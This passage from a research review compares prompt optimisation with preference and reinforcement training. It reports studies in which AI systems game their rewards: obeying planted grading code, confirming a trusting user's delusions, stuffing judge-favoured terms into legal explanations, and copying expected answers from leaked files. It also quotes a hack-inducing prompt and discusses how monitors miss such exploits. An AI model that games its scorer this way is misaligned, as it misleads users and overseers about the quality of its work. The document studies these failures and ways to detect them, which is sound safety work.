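The results also depended heavily on the judge, the number of pairs used to write the prompt, and the prompt's format. With a Gemma model as the judge, the prompt's win rate against DPO on general requests was 29% instead of 58%. On common misconceptions, the win rate under the same judge was 93% when the prompt was written from 20 pairs, 27% from 30 and 75% from 40. Rewriting the same rules as a numbered list instead of prose lowered the average win rate over five datasets from 70% to 47%.

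Krishnan and colleagues also chose the rule-writing model for each dataset after seeing which did best. When one model wrote the rules for every dataset, the average win rate against DPO was between 69% and 71%. They didn't tune DPO, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. Still, a support manager could make 20 comparisons in an afternoon, then read and correct the resulting page of rules.

The exception was general requests, where the prompt barely beat the original model while DPO won 70% of the time. That dataset covers questions with no common subject. A few rules can't describe what people want from all of them, but DPO didn't have to put what it learned into words.

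### How much the results vary

Many of the gains in this literature are no larger than the differences between repeated measurements. The clearest case is AIME, where Qwen3 8B with the original prompt scored 27.3% in the GEPA paper and 47.3% in *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026). Different settings for running the model probably explain much of this gap. The untrained model's score in Chen's study was higher than its score after 24,000 rollouts of GRPO in the GEPA paper. MIPROv2 lowered the score from 27.3% to 20.0% in the GEPA paper but raised it from 47.3% to 58.0% in Chen's study.

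A prompt's measured gain can also shrink when it is retested. *GEPA* reports that its AIME prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 59.3%, compared with 49.3% for the original prompt. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA's released prompt five times, and it averaged less than the 50.7% their own method scored.

That method, ReAPO, is much simpler than GEPA. A single agent runs the system on the training cases, studies the worst failures and rewrites the prompt. It repeats this about five times and keeps the prompt with the best training score. GPT-4.1 Mini both wrote the prompts and did the tasks in a comparison of the two methods on the six public tasks. Their confidence intervals largely overlapped on five tasks, and GEPA scored clearly higher on the sixth, PUPA. However, GEPA's intervals come from retesting fixed prompts. A new search would produce a different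 prompt, so the full uncertainty is larger. ReAPO's searches cost $17.40 in total and GEPA's cost $64.50.

Chen simplified the method further. A frozen model reads a few random examples and writes a prompt, and the method keeps that prompt if it beats the best so far on validation cases. It doesn't critique errors or maintain a pool of competing prompts. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it matched GEPA's average of 61.1% over the six tasks while using 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA, but Chen's method made up the difference on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. On HoVer, it needed as many rollouts as GEPA, after a shorter run had done poorly. Chen ran the comparison with only one random seed.

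Chen's other experiment examined StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts, while the model doing the task stays frozen. Removing the training changed average classification accuracy by less than half a point and cut the compute by about two thirds. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. On a set of instruction-writing tasks, the untrained version scored 4.4 points lower but caught up when it ran about three times as long. These studies compare ways of searching over text, and suggest that much of GEPA's advantage over GRPO may come from trying several prompts and keeping the best.

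Prompt searches can also fail outright. GEPA has an optional step that merges parts of different prompts. With Qwen3 8B on IFBench, the version with this step scored about 9 points below the original prompt in both the GEPA paper and Chen's study. Dumitrescu and colleagues at the automation company UiPath found more failures when they tested five business tasks with GPT-5. Four of them appear here.

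| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up insurance claims | 57.3% | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| Scheduling meetings | 44.0% | 70.0% | 85.9% |
| Answering product questions | 83.7% | 73.3% | 92.6% |
| Routing customer support requests | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

GEPA lost on product questions and ReAPO fell short on insurance claims for a similar reason. The agent had to submit its answer through a tool, and with the new prompts it sometimes didn't. When the researchers changed the test to force a final answer, GEPA scored 85.2% on product questions, slightly above the original prompt, and ReAPO overtook GEPA on insurance claims. ReAPO's mistake came from an early instruction to return the answer as plain text, which every later prompt inherited. GEPA can recover from such a mistake by going back to another prompt in its pool.

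On customer support, changes to the prompt kept disrupting the agent's use of its tools, and both optimisers returned the original prompt, leaving performance unchanged. In another test, with GPT-4.1 Mini routing the requests, ReAPO kept a new prompt that scored 76.3% on the test cases, compared with 79.8% for the original. The intervals overlap slightly, but a better score on the training cases didn't guarantee an improvement on the test cases.

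There is less evidence on how much preference training varies from run to run. The confidence intervals of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reflect the sample of test replies, not repeated training, and Krishnan and colleagues tested one DPO recipe on one base model. The best clue comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests of the extra term in PlurPO's training. At strengths of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the endorsement rate was 43.4%, 49.4% and 33.2%. Each figure has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so the first two may not really differ, but the fall at 0.8 is too large to attribute to the choice of test replies. A team that trained only once at any of these settings could easily get a lucky result and assume it was dependable.

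### Combining prompt search with training

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. *P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts to help some of those attempts succeed. After each pass through a set of mathematics problems, the method collects the ones that the model solved at most once in six tries, and GEPA searches for prompts that help with them. On the next pass, the model attempts these problems with the new prompts. The training step then makes its successful answers more likely in response to the problem without the prompt, so the finished model doesn't need the prompts.

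With Qwen3 4B, the combined method averaged 63.0% on six mathematics tests after training on one dataset and 64.7% after training on another. GRPO alone, also with six attempts per problem, averaged 54.8% and 60.5%. The prompt search uses extra rollouts, equal to about two more attempts per problem, but giving GRPO eight attempts didn't help, as it averaged 54.9% and 56.4%.

When the researchers left the prompts in the training input, the average on the second dataset was 55.6%, below GRPO alone, because the model had come to depend on instructions it no longer received in the test. Replacing GEPA with a single round of self-criticism also did worse than GRPO alone, averaging 50.4% and 47.8% on the two datasets. A stronger model, Kimi K2, was no better at writing the prompts. The average on the first dataset was 58.5% with its prompts, compared with 63.0% when Qwen wrote its own.

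The GRPO results also hint at how much training can vary. On the second dataset, going from six attempts to eight lowered the average by 4.1 points, and twelve attempts did little better than eight. More attempts shouldn't in themselves make training worse, so chance may have played a part. The drop is as large as the combined method's lead on that dataset. But the combined method beat six-attempt GRPO by 3.9 to 8.2 points in all six pairings of model and dataset, which chance is unlikely to explain.

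The experiment shows that adding prompt search to training can beat training alone. The main results don't include prompt search alone, with the weights frozen, so they can't show that the combination beats both of its parts. The rewards came from checking answers to mathematics problems, so the gains may not carry over to scores from a judge or a reward model.

### Where each approach has won

Prompt optimisation helps most when the original prompt leaves out something that a few sentences can supply, such as a search strategy. It also works well for preferences about a single subject, which a short list of rules can capture. Its success depends on the optimiser model's existing knowledge of the task. When Dumitrescu and colleagues gave GPT-5 only total scores, its prompts for database queries and product questions scored less than a point lower than when it had access to individual failures.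 On scheduling meetings, an unfamiliar workflow with its own rules, the prompts it wrote from total scores alone lowered performance from 51.4% to 36.1%, while those it wrote with access to the failures raised it to 71.1%. A support company whose policies are unpublished will therefore probably need to provide detailed feedback on individual failures.

Training the weights has worked better than optimising the prompt when preferences covered too many subjects for a short list of rules, and in the one direct test on a stubborn habit, siding with the user. It also scored higher on AIME, but by only two problems. Its gains on preferences depended on good preference pairs. DPO on pairs from general requests improved the model, while DPO on pairs meant to teach it the stance of human advisers made it flatter users more.

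None of these experiments compares an optimised prompt with standard RLHF, which trains the language model against a separately learned reward model. The GRPO experiments used task scores as the reward, and the preference-training experiments used DPO and a variant of it.

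## Reward hacking, and whether it can be seen and removed

A higher score means better replies only while the score tracks true quality. Preference training has the longest record of scores rising without quality improving, but this can also happen when the weights are frozen.

### Overoptimisation in preference training

To see when a score stops tracking quality, researchers need reliable judgements of thousands of replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of replies, then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the replies with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

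Simple curves described the result. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in true score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where the first curve is for best-of-n selection and the second for reinforcement learning. The constant $a$ reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and $b$ how quickly its errors take over. Both differ between the two methods and between reward models. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, for example, selection gains most at $d=2$, where the KL divergence is 4, and has lost the whole gain by $d=4$. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Because a model supplied the "true" score, the curves are better evidence about the shape of the decline than about when a particular training run will reach it.

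DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can be wrong in similar ways. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and related methods. The decline often began before the end of the first pass through the training data.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for both results. Any scorer compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness and tone, into one number, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can earn the same reward. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. This explanation doesn't depend on changing the model's weights, so it would also apply to a prompt optimiser.

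### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The company traced the problem partly to the scorer. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

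This can happen even when neither signal is new or broken. Suppose, as an invented example, that the support assistant's primary reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while customers rate them 0.5 and 1.0. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.95 to 0.46. If they make up 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.70.

The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small user tests showed a problem. Some experts had been uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness and released the update because its results were good. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists changes to both training techniques and system prompts among the remedies.

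The case shows that changing the reward can do harm at a very large scale, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It can't show whether a prompt optimised on the same ratings would have done better. But if that prompt had told the model to agree with users, anyone who read it could have seen the instruction.

### Penalties written during training

More recent work shows the reward score diverging from quality under controlled conditions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on two tasks. In the first, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, it wrote short stories, and the reward model had been trained on readers' preferences.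 The researchers estimated true quality with an external benchmark for each task, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for stories.

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising for all 200 training steps. The benchmark scores rose, peaked and fell.

Their remedy, Dynalize, adds written penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies with their rewards. It looks for undesirable habits among the replies that scored above average, because those are the ones that training reinforces. It can add one penalty at a time, such as a penalty for stacking several questions together. A judge then checks every reply against the current list, and the reward becomes

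$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\,k(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $k$ is the number of penalties the reply triggers. The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies trigger it.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | Final benchmark score | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
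| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The runs with penalties scored lower with the reward model but higher on the benchmarks. They also beat the best benchmark results that the runs without penalties reached at any point, so stopping those runs early would not have achieved as much. Some decline remained, from 3.92 to 3.80 in counselling and from 62.1 to 60.5 in stories.

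GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so grading bias could have favoured the model trained with those penalties. When another model, Kimi K3, graded the benchmark, the average scores over the last steps were 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without.

Someone reading a single conversation could easily miss many of the habits, because they would look harmless in any one reply. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". Scores on the counselling benchmark fell most in the part that measures whether replies sound natural and not formulaic.

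Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one, then trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000. Training against it produced the same rise and decline on the benchmark, mostly through different habits. The new reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the old one, so this measure was of little use for predicting how either would behave under optimisation. Training on whole conversations instead of single replies didn't prevent the decline either.

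All of these runs changed the weights, so the differences between them are evidence about the scorer. The successful version combined a learned reward with written criteria, but it can respond only to habits that have already appeared, and the judge has to read every reply.

### Hacking with frozen weights

Wahi encountered similar problems over several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In one task, a system had to flag faulty contract clauses and explain the faults, and a judge compared its explanations with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no gain in precision.

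Nothing in the earlier rewrites indicated that the judge gave higher scores for these terms. The search found this because adding the words was an easier way to raise the score than improving the analysis. The same could happen at a support company if its judge rated replies as more accurate when they contained "according to our policy". The optimiser might then add the phrase to every reply, including those that invent a policy.

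In the second case, the optimiser was rewriting a judge's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge answered in loose prose that lacked the expected ratings. The program that read its answers hit an error and silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average rating error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the placeholder prompt as the best candidate. A person discovered the mistake during an audit.

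A constant score of 3 can have a lower average error than a real judge because 3 is near the middle of the ratings. If the reference ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and a lenient judge gives 4 every time, the judge's average error is 1. The constant 3 has an average error of about 0.67, although it contains no information about the code.

Errors in the labels can do similar damage. In another of Wahi's cases, a data-processing bug had labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the faulty label and marked the answer wrong, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This change improved agreement with the labels but made the system worse at checking contracts.

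These are field reports, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, so the exact percentages matter less than the mechanisms. The mechanisms show that freezing the model does not protect against reward hacking when the optimiser can write whatever the scorer favours.

### When a tighter instruction counts as a hack

How often prompt optimisers produce such prompts depends on what counts as hacking. Singhal and colleagues examined prompts for 148 writing requests with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. They call a prompt hacked if it restricts the reply's structure or format more than the rules require, in a way that makes the reply more likely to pass. Restrictions on content don't count.

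In one example, the request was for at least 50 sentences, but the optimised prompt required exactly 65. Another request allowed a word to appear three to five times, but the optimised prompt required exactly three.

| Source of the prompt | Prompts flagged as hacked | Requests on which all 20 replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal edits | 31% | 75.7% |
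| Original requests | 12.8% | 0%, by selection |

The last row shows how uncertain the label is, because those prompts had not been optimised. One asked for start-up ideas for developing regions and required the answer to be in English, which the judge flagged because the criteria didn't include it. GPT-4.1 was the only judge, deciding by a majority of three votes, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. The difference between 86% and 37% is therefore more informative than either number.

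Many of the flagged prompts also seem mild. Aiming for 250 words when the limit is 300 leaves room for error, and the reply still satisfies the request. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions limit the model needlessly and can cause unexpected results in later use, but they didn't measure whether the replies got worse. By the usual definition of reward hacking, some of these prompts are hacks and others are just cautious.

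They suggest two reasons for PrefPO's lower rate but didn't test either. Choosing the better of two sets of outputs may encourage smaller edits than criticising one set, and PrefPO rewrites only the losing prompt, so restrictions have fewer chances to accumulate. Both optimisers left the weights frozen and used the same criteria, so the result suggests that the search procedure affects how much hacking occurs.

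### The same flawed rewards for prompts and weights

Biddulph and Carroll gave a prompt optimiser and reinforcement learning the same faulty rewards. They built three environments in which they knew the exploit in advance.

| Environment | Task | Flaw in the reward | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint pointing to a wrong answer | The hinted answer earns the reward | Giving the hinted answer |
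| Targeted Sycophancy | Replies to simulated users who ask about a delusional idea | Agreement earns the reward if the user's history shows uncritical trust in AI | Agreeing with a trusting user's idea |
| Word Chain | Linking two words through common phrases, then listing reasons why each link might be invalid | The judge reads the self-criticism before scoring the links | Omitting or softening the self-criticism |

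The hints came in six forms, including a belief stated by the user and a fake piece of grading code. In Targeted Sycophancy, one user asks whether new streetlights contain cameras that watch her. If her past conversations show that she checks what the assistant tells her, a reasonable answer earns the reward. If they show that she follows it blindly, the model earns more by confirming her fear.

GEPA searched for a better system prompt for a frozen Qwen3-30B-A3B, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 as the optimiser model and a limit of 1,000 scored replies. Reinforcement learning trained the same model through LoRA, using the same rewards and no KL penalty. Each configuration ran three times.

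Three measurements matter here:

- The hacking rate is the share of test cases offering an exploit in which the model used it.
- True reward scores what the task should have rewarded. In Hinted MMLU it is correct answers, and in Targeted Sycophancy it applies the reasonable criteria to every user. In Word Chain it averages a verdict on the links alone with a verdict on whether the self-criticism is genuine.
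- Verbalisation covers only the replies that hacked. It is the share for which a judge finds the exploit clearly stated, in the system prompt for GEPA and in the model's written reasoning for reinforcement learning.

To check the judges, two people each labelled 120 items. The judges agreed with them 88% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time.

In all three environments, among models that hacked often, the optimised prompts described the exploit more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. For the questions with fake grading code, the highest-scoring prompt included an instruction to find the code and choose the letter given there, "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". With this prompt, the model hacked in 98% of the cases where it could, and received a proxy reward of 0.90 but a true reward of 0.38.

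The trained models rarely explained themselves so directly. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user believed the answer was A and that it should understand why. It then chose A without giving the user's belief as the reason. Such passages are hard to classify. Claude Opus 5, when used instead of GPT-5 to judge verbalisation, disagreed with GPT-5 on 18% of the reasoning samples but only 4% of the prompts. If Opus were always right, verbalisation in the trained models that hacked most in Targeted Sycophancy would rise from 45% to about 75%. Biddulph and Carroll conclude that the prompts would still be clearly ahead overall.

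A prompt is also easier to check than the model's reasoning, because one text covers all cases. A reviewer has to read the reasoning reply by reply, and it may not reveal a habit that appears only with unusual inputs. The important line can be hard to find in a long prompt, so Biddulph and Carroll tried removing segments that didn't affect the reward. They could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter prompts stated the exploit as often as the originals.

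### Deleting the exploit

If people can read an exploit in the prompt, they can also remove it. Biddulph and Carroll asked Gemini 3 Pro to delete the passages that encouraged hacking and keep the useful instructions. The edits generally lowered proxy reward, raised true reward and reduced hacking.

In one version of the test, the editor received a description of the specific hack, and in the other, only a general definition of exploiting a flaw in the evaluation. The two worked about equally well in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, but not in Word Chain.

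| Word Chain prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised by GEPA | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with the hack described | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with a general definition | 0.41 | 43% |

The general definition failed because the editor was given the system prompt but not the users' messages. Every user had asked for a critique, but without that information, an instruction to leave critiques out looked like a choice of style. Someone reviewing the support company's prompt would face the same difficulty, because "Always mention the grace period" looks helpful unless the reviewer knows that no such period exists.

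Even the better edit left about half of the hacking in place, but trained weights offer no such passage to delete.

### How much each method exploits

Reinforcement learning reached a higher proxy reward than any optimised prompt in two of the three environments, but it needed far more calls to the task model. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that GEPA explores less thoroughly because it makes a few large changes, while training makes many small ones.

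Their experiment uses the same reward and task model for both methods, so it is better evidence than most comparisons about the difference between changing text and changing weights. But when the reward is flawed, a lower score may be a good thing. If the prompt search doesn't find that agreeing with trusting users raises the score, those users get better answers. The lower score is a drawback mainly for a developer who wants to use the search to find every flaw in the reward that training might exploit.

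In that case, GEPA did better when it was shown examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. In Word Chain, these examples raised the final proxy reward by 0.18. The resulting prompt could give a developer a readable account of what the trained model has learned, although it may be incomplete.

The results don't show how standard preference training would behave. The rewards came from answer checks and language-model judges, with no reward model learned from people's choices. Standard training also includes a KL penalty, which might have limited the hacking. Tests in three environments with planted exploits also can't show how often either method would find unplanned ones.

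A model may also exploit flaws outside the scorer. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models exploit social regulations without being directly asked to find loopholes, and argues for examining the training and the surrounding rules as well as the model. For example, a support assistant rewarded for avoiding refunds might find a technically valid reason to reject each claim, and a judge that checks only for invented policies would approve those rejections.

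### Does readable mean safe?

The case for prompts as a safety measure depends on the exploit appearing in the text, but several details of the experiment suggest that it will not always appear there.

Three of the four versions of GEPA asked the optimiser model to look for exploits. Biddulph and Carroll added this request because the models seemed reluctant to propose hacks. The request could make the main result partly circular, since a model told to write down exploits will probably do so, and they therefore examined the ordinary version, which lacked it, separately. In Hinted MMLU, the ordinary version's prompts stated the exploit about as often as the other versions' prompts did. In each of the other two environments, only one ordinary run produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%. In Word Chain, verbalisation was 32% for that run's prompts, compared with 93% at the same hacking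 rate for prompts from searches told to find exploits, and 1% for trained models.

The ordinary search therefore still did better than the trained models' reasoning, but one run is very little evidence. The run also suggests that a company using an ordinary optimiser could get a prompt that causes hacking but whose wording doesn't make this clear.

The choice of hacks also favoured prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll used ones that a model can carry out without written reasoning. More complicated hacks, such as tampering with a program's tests, usually require written reasoning, where a monitor can often detect them. In those cases, Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to be about as revealing as the reasoning, and not necessarily more so.

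Reading an optimised prompt can also miss exploits that were already habits of the model, because the prompt shows only what the search added. In an early version of Word Chain, the request for self-criticism was weaker, and the model seldom criticised itself under any prompt. The optimiser had nothing to add, so the exploit didn't appear in the text. Similarly, if the support assistant already invents grace periods and the judge scores them highly, an optimised prompt may never mention them.

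Some prompts encouraged hacking indirectly. One described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and the model copied the script's answer more often. Another recommended words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A third told the model never to use a weak link in a word chain and always to make the chain three words long. When it couldn't do both, it used a weak link and didn't admit it. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice such lines. That seems likely for the grading script, but two sensible-looking rules that sometimes conflict are much easier to overlook.

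The monitor can also flag prompts that cause little hacking, as it did for 30 of the 56 such prompts in Hinted MMLU. Most of those 30 contained an instruction to hack, but the model didn't reliably follow it. In some questions, for example, the user told the model not to rely on its previous answer, while the system prompt told it to repeat that answer. Removing the user's instruction raised one prompt's average reward from 0.69 to 0.87.

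Wahi's vocabulary case is a harder test of readability, because a preamble of standard legal terms does not look dishonest. A reviewer might reasonably take it for house style. People could recognise it as a hack only after someone compared the pass rate with the system's ability to find faulty clauses.

### Checks outside the optimiser's control

That comparison worked because the second measurement didn't come from the judge used to optimise the prompt. Held-out test cases can reveal a prompt that is overfitted to particular examples, but if the same judge scores them, its preferred vocabulary would raise those scores too. Detecting overfitting to the judge requires an independent scorer, such as expert review or a count of faults found.

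Wahi's system splits each larger set of cases once, before optimisation, and never shows the held-out part to the models that write or review prompts. It warns if the score on the training cases improves while the held-out score doesn't. With 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5, which is some evidence that the improvement was general. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case could move the score by 12 to 25 points, and the check could detect only large failures.

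A second defence is a set of fixed rules for accepting changes. Before a new prompt takes effect, a program limits the number of edits and added examples, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the output format is intact. A language model then reviews the edit, but it can't approve anything the program has rejected. If the pass rate falls after the change, the system restores the old prompt. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six followed a drop in performance, including one from 88.9% to 33.3%.

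These rules would have stopped the empty rubric because it broke the output format. They would probably have allowed the vocabulary preamble because it was a valid edit that raised the score. Wahi also lists failures for which no fixed rule is available, such as a judge that rates a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal contract term.

The third defence came from an accident. To pass one of the 47 contract cases, the system had to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, yet some runs passed all 47 cases. In those runs, the system had found files with earlier results and copied the expected answers, which required no change to its prompt or weights. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%.

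Wahi now plants an impossible case in each set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This takes little effort and can reveal a leak that nobody had thought of. But it catches only methods that pass every case, so a prompt that exploits the judge to pass 80% of cases would not trigger an investigation.

Independent checks and planted cases can work as well for weight training as for prompt optimisation, but rules about individual edits can't, because a training step has no sentences to inspect. Biddulph and Carroll propose that a developer first optimise a prompt against the planned reward, read the prompt for exploits and repair the reward before training any weights. In Hinted MMLU, that would mean removing the hints from the data, and in Word Chain, hiding the self-criticism from the judge.

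Baldo and colleagues had a list of known exploits and thousands of examples when they retrained their reward model, but other exploits still emerged during training. This suggests that such repairs can be incomplete, so a developer who repairs the reward after a prompt search would need to keep checking the model during training with a measure that the reward doesn't include.

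## What else changes: output drift

Baldo and colleagues' counselling model developed a habit of opening replies with "Okay", which is an example of output drift. Such drift can occur whether or not it raises the score. There are four kinds, and each takes a different comparison to detect.

| Kind of drift | What a developer compares |
|---|---|
| Side effects of one optimisation | Outputs before and after, on requests the optimiser was not meant to affect |
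| Accumulation over repeated rounds | Every successive version, on old tasks as well as new ones |
| Fading over a long conversation | How well the model follows the same instruction at the first turn and at later turns |
| Replacement of the underlying model | The same prompt and test cases on the old model and the new one |

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a side effect of training that spread across several models. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming, and no evaluation had flagged a problem.

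Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in the optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included instructions to use playful, unpretentious language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

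The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score outputs with creature words higher than outputs to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt.

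Later training may have reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to the prompt in Codex, its coding product.

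The scorer caused the original problem by overrating creature metaphors. The problem spread to other personalities because they all shared the same weights. A Nerdy prompt on a frozen model might also have produced goblins, but it couldn't have affected the 97.5% of responses generated without it.

### Lost variety

Researchers measure variety by drawing several replies to the same prompt and calculating how much they differ in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for Olmo 3, drawing 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks. Olmo 3 is an open model with seven billion weights, and its developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the original model's variety.

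| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. DPO removed a further 23% in Instruct but only 4% in Think, which had little variety left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data, since Think had learned from the reasoning of only two other models. However, they did not vary the data and the method separately, and Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, so the two models share some of their training.

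Some lost variety is an improvement, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also gives fewer different ones. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions both lost about 63% of their variety, but a judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The version trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all its variety and won about half its comparisons. Less variety might suit a company that wants its support assistant to explain returns the same way every time, but it would not suit a novelist looking for ideas.

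Training can also make a model harder to redirect with a prompt. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF to train models to favour one side in everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as putting the individual or the group first. As expected, the models increasingly chose that side by default. They also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to, even on topics left out of the training. This effect grew with more training steps and with a weaker KL penalty.

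Most of the failures occurred because the models had become worse at recognising which answer matched the requested view, not because they refused. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues made their training data deliberately one-sided, whereas real preference training mixes many aims, so the effect in deployed models is probably smaller. But the result still matters to anyone combining the two approaches. If the support company heavily trains its assistant to be brief, a later instruction to explain a legal notice in full may work less well than it would have before.

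### Forgetting old skills

Training on a new task can also make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much a model forgets seems to depend on whether it learns from its own replies, as in PPO and GRPO, or from answers someone else wrote.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. They tried dozens of settings and then tested the trained models on unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO, scores on those benchmarks barely moved as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by losing older abilities.

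Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and a model learning from its own replies tends to find one close to its existing behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the model least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The protection against forgetting therefore seems to come from staying close to the original behaviour, which reinforcement learning happens to encourage.

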